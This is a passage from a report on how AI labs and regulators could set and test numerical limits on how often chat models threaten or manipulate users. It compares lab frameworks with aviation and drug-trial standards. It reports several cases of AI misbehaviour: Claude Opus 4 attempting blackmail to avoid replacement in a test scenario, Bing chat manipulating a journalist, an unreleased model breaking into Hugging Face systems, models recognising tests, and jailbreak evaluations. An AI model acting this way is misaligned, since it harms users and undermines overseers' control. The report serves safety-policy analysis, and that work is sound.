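Of these methods, only a random sample of real traffic supports an upper bound on the failure rate without requiring the lab to guess where the failures are. It should therefore be the basis of a release test, with a margin for the simulation's past errors. Labs can also use targeted tests to refine the estimate for known risks and a tail forecast to anticipate worse queries, but they shouldn't relax the limit because the forecast is low.

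To estimate the failure rate in long conversations, a lab can randomly sample real conversations, have a simulated user continue them with the new model, and count how many fail. The count gives an upper bound on the failure rate with simulated users. This bound is more reliable for real users the more closely the simulated users matched them in conversations with earlier models. No one has yet published a comparison for manipulation like the one OpenAI made for single replies.

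## What do labs and regulators require before release?

By the end of 2026, the leading AI labs had published rules for releasing new models, and the European Union and California had passed laws that apply to them. Most of the main rules and laws set levels of dangerous ability at which a lab has to add protections. None of them limits how often a chat model may threaten or manipulate its users. Labs do test how their models behave in conversation, but they usually compare the results with the previous model's, and senior staff then judge whether the new model is good enough.

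### Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a lab must take precautions. A failure-rate threshold limits how often a model misbehaves. The lot tolerance in acceptance sampling is a failure-rate threshold, but labs mostly use capability thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

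Some of these thresholds are numerical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safety testing of Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026, and lists four tests that indicate whether a model is at the Critical level in biology. In one, the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus's outer shell will package genetic material. The threshold is a rank correlation of 0.6 between its predictions and the real results. Astra scored 0.528, and it also fell short on the other three tests.

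OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. A lab therefore need not withhold a model that crosses a capability threshold, whereas a product that exceeds the lot tolerance should fail its test.

A capability threshold also gives little information about how a model treats its users. A model could manipulate people expertly when asked to but never do so unasked. The model behind Bing chat was weak by today's standards and would hardly have reached any of these levels, yet it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

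Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023 and revised several times since, also mainly covers dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the subject of this report because it added harmful manipulation to its capability levels in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm.

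That is still a limit on ability, not on how often a model tries to manipulate people. A clumsy model that tried to manipulate 1 user in 1,000 would stay below it, while a very persuasive model that behaved perfectly might exceed it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in experiments that a model that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often was not significantly better at changing people's minds.

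### Manipulation of the public and of individual users

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risks to test for before release, but it dropped this category when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to address persuasion and manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o the same month.

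OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements and published in May 2026. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. For the other three risks, the company estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be and defines three tiers of capability, but it has no such tiers for manipulation.

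OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before it. This is reasonable for its examples, which are influence operations, election interference and other organised campaigns. A single post written for a propaganda campaign can look exactly like one written for an honest campaigner, and only the pattern across many accounts reveals the operation. But the argument does not apply to a chatbot that manipulates the person it is talking to. That harm is usually visible in the conversation itself, so a lab can test for it before release.

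In the same framework, OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes conduct by a model acting on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot that tried to blackmail a user could fall under extortion. However, the tiers for this risk describe how autonomous and deceptive a model can be, and most of them are also exploratory.

Scale is another obstacle. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a chatbot manipulated 500 users in a week, those would be 500 separate incidents, and probably none would come close to meeting the definition.

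### Tests on deliberately difficult conversations

OpenAI tests how its models treat individual users and publishes the results in system cards. The main chat tests for Astra used what OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, which are conversations based on difficult examples from real use. For each category of harm, OpenAI reported the share of responses that complied with its policies. It concluded that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. The company ran the tests without the additional filters that protect users of the finished product.

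Other tests cover behavior closer to manipulation. In one set, a realistic but adversarial simulated user holds a long conversation about mental health or self-harm, or becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The conversation changes with the model's replies. Separate tests cover conversations with users under 18, in which the model should not engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

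OpenAI chose test cases that its models handled badly, as it did for GPT-5, so none of these scores is a failure rate in ordinary use. It warns repeatedly that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

Suppose a model responds safely in 80% of these difficult conversations and always responds safely elsewhere. If 1 in 100 real conversations is that difficult, the model fails in 0.2% of all real conversations. If only 1 in 10,000 is, it fails in 0.002%. The score is 80% in both cases, so readers can't calculate the overall failure rate from it unless they know how common the difficult conversations are.

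Comparing two models on the same difficult conversations can favour the new one if those conversations were chosen because the old model failed in them. If an old and a new model each fail in 1,000 of the same million conversations, but share only half of those failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50% on a test built from the old model's failures, although they are equally safe. This may be one reason why, in OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, the company's challenging prompts did little better than chance at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

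Such selection clearly affects the tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. On one set of biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the requests and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to its training. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which supports this explanation. But OpenAI also notes that it expected the older models to score low because of how the prompts were made.

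The failure rate also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. For long simulated conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that are safe. If 99% of messages were safe in 100 conversations with 20 model messages each, 20 messages would be unsafe. These could all be in one conversation or spread across 20, so the share of conversations with a failure could be between 1% and 20%.

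Anthropic's tests raise similar difficulties. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a test set in a fictional office, where the model read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 84% doesn't indicate how often it would threaten a real user. The company released the model. Anthropic's later system cards also report automated audits, in which one model probes another for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These audits, too, are mainly useful for comparing models.

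### An example with real counts

The clearest failure rates in OpenAI's system card come from coding. The company used deployment simulation on tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 50,319 tasks, and a grader looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.083% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 (0.131%). Neither received a flag at severity 4.

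If the tasks are independent, these counts imply with 95% confidence that the rate of severity-3 flags for GPT-6 Sol is below about 0.11%. By the rule of three, the rate of severity-4 flags is below about 0.006%, or 1 in 17,000. OpenAI could have set a limit for each severity level before the test and checked whether the model met it, but it used the counts to show a 36% improvement instead.

The coding results cannot replace a test of conversations. OpenAI treats them as a signal about risk inside the company, because employees' tasks differ from the public's. Models may also have recognised some tasks as tests. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this in 4.76% of tasks and Astra's in 8.83%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When the researchers excluded every task in which any model showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6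 Sol.

The total also does not show that flags for exfiltration, which means moving data where it should not go, became more common while milder flags fell from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%.

### What can stop a release

OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly for such reasons. The *Frontier Governance Framework* more generally requires OpenAI to add protections before deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold.

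OpenAI's framework does not put a number on acceptable risk. For capabilities, OpenAI at least decides beforehand which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but its conclusion also reflects a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is close to the logic of the consumer's risk, because an inconclusive test counts against the model.

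OpenAI's chat tests, by contrast, mainly check whether the new model is better than the old one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the case for releasing Astra, makes seven main points, five of which compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra does worse in one of the five, as its written reasoning is less useful than Sol's for detecting misbehaviour.

Such comparisons can show progress without showing that the result is good enough. In tests with deliberately tricky workplace tasks, Astra with its default instructions caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 3.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 3.0% is tolerable depends on how often such tasks occur and how much damage follows, not on the older model's score.

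Comparisons between models can also reward weak tests. The system card reports that a new model did slightly worse than its predecessor in a few categories, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose the old model failed on 8 of 400 prompts and the new one on 14 of another 400. That 75% rise would not be significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.2), and with fewer prompts, an even larger rise would also not be significant. A lab that only has to avoid a significant decline therefore has a reason to test less, whereas acceptance sampling gives it a reason to test more, because a smaller sample makes it harder to meet the required consumer's risk.

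OpenAI has since proposed a more demanding approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a lab should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and incident investigation.

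OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out controls for three stages: research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Some of the controls are very precise. For example, OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has not published a comparable figure for conversations, which would be a maximum rate of severe failures.

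The closest thing to a published failure-rate threshold comes from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made release conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. MASK consists of prompts that give a model a reason to lie, so the rate has the same weakness as OpenAI's scores on difficult conversations. The limit is also very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of every 100 such situations would pass.

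### What the law adds

The rule that best matches the definition of a severe failure is the EU AI Act's ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects individuals as well as the public at large. The Act does not specify how often a system may do this by accident, and nobody can show that a chat model will never do it. A regulator would have to decide whether a rare, unintended failure counts as a manipulative technique.

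The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more detailed rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory has to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Like OpenAI's framework, the Code focuses mainly on scale, and it covers the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

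Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks, decide what level of risk they will accept, and hold back a model that exceeds it. The EU therefore requires a threshold but lets each company choose it. OpenAI's exploratory entry on manipulation appears to fall short of these requirements, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* is only the public summary of what OpenAI prepares under the Code, and the full version may contain more. Although the law sets no numerical threshold, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

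California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. The law is aimed at catastrophes and does not require companies to get the state's approval before releasing a model. OpenAI used one document to meet both sets of requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework is for practices that go beyond them.

Disclosure can help outsiders check whether a lab followed its own release rule. A specific rule, such as "no more than 1 severe failure per 100,000 sessions, with 95% confidence", is much easier to check than one that requires only "acceptable risk".

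### What labs have reported

Even without a fixed limit, outsiders could judge a model if labs published enough detail about their tests. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes of similar prompts were related, which readers need to calculate a reliable confidence bound. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

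Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports how many test prompts led to a harmful response, but not how many responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total, and four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt was therefore 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Each of those four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

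Kaur proposes a form that labs could fill in for each category of harm. Its fields include the unit of the test, the number of failures and trials, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between similar prompts, and the upper confidence bound. A lab would already have most of this information after a test.

Reporting has improved in some respects. The GPT-6 Astra card gives exact counts for its coding results and 95% confidence intervals in its table of jailbreak tests. Astra refused 98.3% of the most severe prompts about violence, for example, with an interval from 96.9% to 99.5%. About 400 independent prompts would produce an interval of that width. If the attacking models wrote many similar prompts, as automated attackers tend to do, the true uncertainty is larger.

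### The requirements compared

The first row of the table describes an acceptance sampling plan for severe failures, with an illustrative limit. The other rows show how closely each existing requirement resembles that plan.

| Requirement | Manipulation or threats covered? | Limit (lot tolerance) | Confidence (consumer's risk) | Compared with | Can it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance sampling plan | yes, as defined before the test | 1 in 1,000 sessions | 5% chance of passing at the limit | the limit | yes |
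| OpenAI's difficult chat tests | partly, for example emotional reliance | none; scores per response or message | intervals for some tests | mainly the previous model | only through judgment |
| OpenAI's capability levels | no | test scores for some abilities | no fixed level | a set level of ability | yes, until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI's governance framework | mass manipulation; extortion by a model | none for manipulation | none | "acceptable" risk | yes, through judgment |
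| Anthropic's scaling policy | not as a failure rate | none for conversations | none | dangerous abilities and overall risk | yes, through judgment |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | yes, if severe and systematic | a level of ability, not a rate | no fixed level | a set level of ability | yes, through a safety review |
| xAI's dishonesty limit | lying under pressure | below 1 in 2 on MASK | none | the limit | yes |
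| EU Code of Practice | manipulation on a large scale | chosen by each company | no fixed level | the company's own tiers | yes |
| California's frontier AI law | only as part of a catastrophe | no failure rate | none | the company's own framework | no approval needed |

xAI's rule is the only one apart from the sampling plan that limits how often a model misbehaves, and it has no confidence requirement. A model with a true dishonesty rate of 52% could pass through luck, and the framework does not specify how small the chance of this must be.

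### Why labs prefer judgment

Labs have reasons for not tying a release to a single number. OpenAI says safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer has a fairly complete list of the ways a wing can fail, but a lab that set a limit for threats and delusions in 2025 might have left out the failures of its 2027 model.

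Tests are also imperfect measures of what a lab wants to know. OpenAI treats a single measurement of ability as a minimum, because a model may turn out to be more capable than a test showed once people find better ways to use it. It also considers how sound each test was, which is sensible because someone has to be able to overrule a score from a broken test. For example, according to the card for Astra, the company had to correct the model's scores on a set of health questions almost three weeks after release because it had configured the test wrongly.

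OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test conversations keep changing. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would become stricter if a lab switched to a grader that caught more failures.

These are good arguments against releasing a model just because it has met a numerical limit, but much weaker arguments against having a limit. A lab could refuse to release any model that fails the test and still use its judgment to hold back one that passes. New kinds of failure would then be a reason for extra caution, and a change of grader a reason to measure the old model again. OpenAI already uses fixed scores in biology, where the tests are at best indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. Counting threats in conversations is a more direct measurement.

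Labs can misjudge what their models are able to do. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. It also announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its newest systems.

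Commercial pressure is another reason to be wary of a standard that a lab can interpret as it goes along. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it said it might release a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above a "medium risk". One argument for the change is that a company's restraint achieves less if the same danger is already available elsewhere. This argument is weaker for threats and manipulation, because a second chatbot that mistreats its users harms additional people.

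## How low should the tolerated failure rate be?

According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), 1.2 billion people use the company's products each week. If a model threatened or manipulated 1 in 1,000 of them each week, it would harm 1.2 million people a week, compared with 1,200 at a rate of 1 in a million. For each failure rate, the table shows how many user-weeks (one person's conversations over one week) a lab would have to observe without a severe failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

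| Users harmed in a week | People, out of 1.2 billion | User-weeks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,200 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 | about 3 billion |

The last column comes from the rule of three, which works for any failure rate but doesn't help in choosing one. To choose a limit, someone has to judge how bad a severe failure is and what could justify exposing people to it.

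When a service grows, its benefits grow along with its harms, so a large number of victims doesn't by itself mean the failure rate is too high. But a test costs the same however many people later use the model, so a lab with a billion users can justify far more testing than a start-up with a thousand.

### Weighing harms against benefits

One approach is to compare the harm that a release would add with the good it would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with the harm side for misuse, such as cyberattacks. It proposes basing limits on expected harm, and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. A lab could estimate the harm from a chatbot that mistreats its users in a similar way, then set it against the benefits. A new model does more good than harm if

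increase in failure rate < average benefit per session / harm per severe failure

Suppose the new model is worth one cent more per session than the old one, and a severe failure does $1,000 of harm. The failure rate could then rise by up to 1 in 100,000 sessions. If a severe failure does $100,000 of harm, the limit is 1 in 10 million. These amounts are invented, and a lab would struggle to defend any dollar figure for the harm a threat does.

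Precautions can also do harm. If a stricter filter prevents one severe failure, such as a threat, per 100,000 sessions but blocks 100 harmless requests in those sessions, the lab has to decide whether that failure is worse than 100 needless refusals. Most of the refusals will be a minor nuisance, but one might be a refusal to answer a question about chest pain.

The same weighing determines how much evidence a lab needs. Suppose a model is either bad or good. Releasing a bad model has a cost C₁, and needlessly delaying a good one has a cost C₂. The lab should release the model if

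P(bad, given the test) × C₁ ≤ P(good, given the test) × C₂

Dividing both sides by P(good, given the test) × C₁ gives

odds that the model is bad, after the test ≤ C₂ / C₁ = 1 / L

where L is the loss ratio, C₁ / C₂. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result for a bad model divided by its probability for a good one. The lab should therefore release the model only if

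likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur works through an example in which releasing a bad model is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and the model is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. The test result must then be at least 100 times as likely for a good model as for a bad one. If a good model fails half as often as a bad one, the lab needs this many independent trials without a failure:

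| Failure rate of the bad model | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The number of trials the lab needs also rises with its prior probability that the model is bad. If a bad model fails 0.1% of the time, the lab needs about 4,800 trials with a prior of 10%, and about 13,600 with a prior of 90%.

The table uses a loss ratio of 100 throughout, which makes sense only if rarer failures are also worse. If all failures are equally harmful, a model that fails 0.01% of the time does a hundredth of the harm of one that fails 1% of the time. If the loss ratio is 100 for the 1% model, it would then be 1 for the 0.01% model, and with even prior odds the rule would allow that model's release without any test. The rule can give a sample size only after someone has judged how harmful the failures are.

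Many people would reject this calculation because it lets trivial gains outweigh serious wrongs. If slightly better recipes are valued at one cent per session, providing them to 100,000 people would justify manipulating one person into leaving a marriage. A defender can reply that delaying a release also harms people, such as someone whose medical emergency the old model misses and the new one would have caught. That is a good reason to count serious benefits, but it doesn't justify counting better recipes. A lab could answer most of the objection by weighing severe failures only against comparably serious benefits.

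### No worse than the previous model

A lab can avoid putting a price on harm by requiring that each new model be about as safe as the last. Drug regulators have a well-developed version of this idea. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes how to show that a treatment is not worse than another by more than a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. For safety, the margin is the largest acceptable increase in the risk of a side effect.

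The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. Suppose a lab accepts an increase of up to 2 severe failures per 100,000 sessions. It estimates an increase of 1, with an interval from a decrease of 1 to an increase of 3. The new model fails the test, because an increase of 3 is still plausible.

This standard is sensible because people will keep using the old model if the lab rejects the new one, so an equally safe replacement does them no additional harm. But small allowed increases in the failure rate compound over successive releases, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each release may have a failure rate 10% higher than the one before, the rate can be 61% higher after five releases and almost ten times as high after 24.

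Medical researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that it can happen when manufacturers test new stents and valves only against the previous generation. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. They simulated each trial, assuming that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials were truly less effective than the standard one. In the median trial, a treatment that passed still had a 56% chance of being less effective. This result depends on the assumed 69%, and some of those treatments would be only trivially worse, but the margins filtered out few inferior treatments.

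*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines the problem in software that developers can update as easily as a chatbot. In one simulation, each proposed update to a diagnostic program lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised another by 1.25, and the two measures switched places with each update. Every update was within the allowed 5-point margin, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. Both measures declined substantially under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, while policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

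Comparing updates only with the original version did not solve the problem. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing only with the original produced the worst results, because the program could lose its earlier gains and still pass. Comparing with the last version gave the best average performance in that simulation because its tests were easier to pass, so a stricter rule can also hold back improvements. For chat models, a reasonable version of the stricter rule would compare each candidate with the lowest failure rate of any earlier model.

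Narrow margins take many sessions to test when failures are rare. Suppose the old and new models both fail in 1 of 10,000 sessions. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new rate is no more than 10% higher, a lab needs about 15.7 million sessions from each model. To show that the rate has no more than doubled, it needs about 157,000 from each. A lab will be tempted to choose a margin based on how many sessions it can run, which the European Medicines Agency calls bad practice. The agency says a company should admit when a feasible trial can't rule out an important difference. It also rejects wider margins based on benefits that a company only expects its product to have.

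An insensitive test makes two models look more alike than they are. If the old model fails 10 times per 100,000 sessions and the new one 20 times, a grader that catches half of the failures will find a difference of 5, not 10. With a margin of 8, a large enough test would pass the new model.

The method also assumes that the old model was safe. A lab whose first chatbot threatened 1 user in 1,000 could keep releasing equally bad ones. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials as well as the latest comparison. A chatbot lab has no such trials, but it can set a fixed maximum failure rate in addition to the comparison.

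### Comparison with people and other products

Perhaps a chatbot should only have to treat people better than the alternatives do. AI developers already reason like this about dangerous abilities when they assess marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for using inconsistent baselines, one of which is human performance.

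The right baseline for a chatbot varies with the conversation, because users have different alternatives. Someone who wants a recipe could use a cookbook, which carries no risk of threats or manipulation. But a person in despair late at night might otherwise call a helpline, wake a friend or talk to nobody, and a chatbot with a small risk of a severe failure could still be their safest option. To judge whether it is, a lab would need to know how often human helpers threaten or manipulate people, per conversation, and there seem to be no good figures for this.

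Even with such figures, the comparison would leave out how widely a flaw spreads. A flaw in a model is present in every conversation at once, whereas a counsellor who manipulates clients harms a limited number of people and may lose the right to practise, while other counsellors carry on unaffected. One correction to the model also reaches every user, which no training course for counsellors can achieve, but this is an advantage only if the lab notices the failures and corrects them quickly.

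Rival chatbots are an easier baseline because a lab can run the same test on them, but using them can cause the same upward creep in failure rates as before. If two labs each accept a failure rate 10% higher than that of the other's latest model, both products can get steadily worse while each lab truthfully reports that it is close to the industry standard.

### Acts that no benefit excuses

Some people find it offensive to tolerate any rate of threats, and think the only acceptable limit is zero. They argue that every user is entitled not to be threatened, and that a million other users' good experiences don't justify a threat to the person who received it.

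"Red lines" in AI policy are a similar idea. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces them to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, and describes a campaign for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. A zero rate of threats is a clear limit, but nobody can verify it, because even 3 million sessions without a threat are compatible with a rate of 1 in a million.

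Taken literally, the limit would forbid every chat model. It would also close every telephone helpline, because no charity can prove that none of its volunteers will ever threaten a caller. We usually accept helplines despite this risk. We hold volunteers to an absolute rule against threatening people, and expect the charity to choose and supervise them carefully and to act on every complaint.

A lab could adopt a similar division. It would never train a model to threaten or manipulate users, and never release one known to do so in ordinary use. It would treat every such failure found in testing as a defect to fix, even if the model had passed. The numerical limit would apply only to failures the lab had not found.

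Not knowing the victims' names doesn't excuse a lab that expects its model to threaten 1,200 people a week. A critic could conclude that the lab knows it will do wrong, but hospitals and airlines also know that some of the people they serve will come to harm. We judge them by whether they took the available precautions and whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Safety engineers express the first condition as a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also discusses. Under that duty, a lab that meets its numerical limit must still remove further failures when it can do so at reasonable cost.

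### How aviation and medicine set limits

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical limits. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets them by the severity of a failure's effects:

| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
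| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that the new aircraft should have fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking the combined probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

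The figures were therefore based on the accident rate of the time and a rough guess at its causes, not on a calculation of what a life is worth. The FAA has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole system have had an acceptable safety record, but it warns against using them alone. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. There is also an absolute design rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

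A lab could divide up a limit in the same way. If it tolerated severe failures affecting 1 user in a million each week, and tracked ten kinds of failure, each kind would get a limit of 1 in 10 million. Showing by testing alone that one kind was within its limit would take about 30 million user-weeks without a failure of that kind, although the same sessions could be used to test for all ten.

Aircraft engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of separate parts instead of testing for a billion hours. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process in which engineers write down what the system must do and verify that the design does it. A chat model doesn't have separate parts with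 known rates of manipulation, and nobody can trace its replies back to a complete specification. A filter adds a second barrier, but it may miss the very threats the model tends to make.

Medicine has no single maximum rate for severe side effects. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and "very rare" means that it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000, but these terms only describe frequency. Regulators may accept a dangerous side effect in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a hay fever remedy. The EMA also doesn't automatically approve a drug that stays within a non-inferiority margin, because it still weighs the drug's benefits and risks as a whole.

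Medicine can accept more risk from some drugs than from others because each drug has a stated purpose and a defined group of patients. A doctor can warn the patient, avoid prescribing the drug to people at special risk and watch for symptoms. The same chatbot helps one person with a recipe and another with a psychotic episode, and usually no one checks who should use it. A user who asks for a recipe also doesn't knowingly accept a small risk of manipulation in return. Labs could come closer to medicine's approach by setting different limits for different uses, with the strictest limits where users have little to gain from the risk.

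### Who should choose the number

The lab bears the producer's risk, and its users bear the consumer's risk. A lab that sets both risks can lower its own by raising theirs, even if everyone who works there is honest.

One standard way to set a limit is to calculate an organisation's "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk it can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A rich company could survive a great many lawsuits from people its chatbot had manipulated, so its capacity is little guide to what those people should have to accept.

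Many labs avoid stating openly what failure rate they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance because it relied on vague terms such as an "appropriate" level of risk. The review notes that the company will operate with some tolerance anyway and recommends that it state the maximum, ideally as a probability and a severity. A lab that releases a model after 3,000 sessions without a failure has in effect accepted that up to 1 session in 1,000 may fail, even if it never wrote this down.

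In aviation, the regulator sets the standard and the manufacturer supplies the evidence. For chat models, an outside body could similarly set the maximum failure rate and the consumer's risk, while the lab could choose a larger sample to reduce its own risk of failing. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives on how much worse a treatment may be, and people harmed by chatbots could be consulted in a similar way. EU law currently lets each company choose its own limit.

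Labs can fairly object that they understand their models better than a regulator does, and that an official number could be out of date within months. Their knowledge is most useful for estimating failure rates and what it would take to reduce them. It gives them no special authority to decide how many people may be threatened, and that decision needn't change with every new model. Until an outside body sets a limit, a lab can at least publish its own before testing, so that others can challenge it.

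### Separate limits for vulnerable users

An overall limit can hide a much higher risk to a small group of people. If a model fails in 1 of 100,000 sessions overall, and all of those failures occur in the 2% of sessions that involve vulnerable users, the failure rate in those sessions is 1 in 2,000.

A tolerated failure rate is harder to defend when one vulnerable group takes all of the risk so that others can have a better product. The best defence is that people can reasonably accept a small risk when everyone shares both the risk and the benefits. Vulnerable groups should therefore have a limit at least as strict as the overall one. If a failure also does them ten times as much harm as it does other users, the expected-harm approach supports a limit ten times lower, which takes ten times as many sessions to test.

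A separate limit could backfire, because the easiest way to meet it is to refuse to talk to anyone who seems distressed. A model that ended every conversation about suicide would never manipulate a suicidal person, but it would leave some people with nobody to talk to. The lab should therefore also measure how often the model needlessly refuses people in this group and how often it helps them, and reject a model that meets the limit only by turning people away.

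Identifying vulnerable people is also difficult and intrusive. A lab can avoid some of this by setting limits for kinds of conversation instead, such as those that mention self-harm, a break-up or a belief that someone is following the user. This protects people who have never told the lab about their health, but it misses those whose distress doesn't show in what they write.

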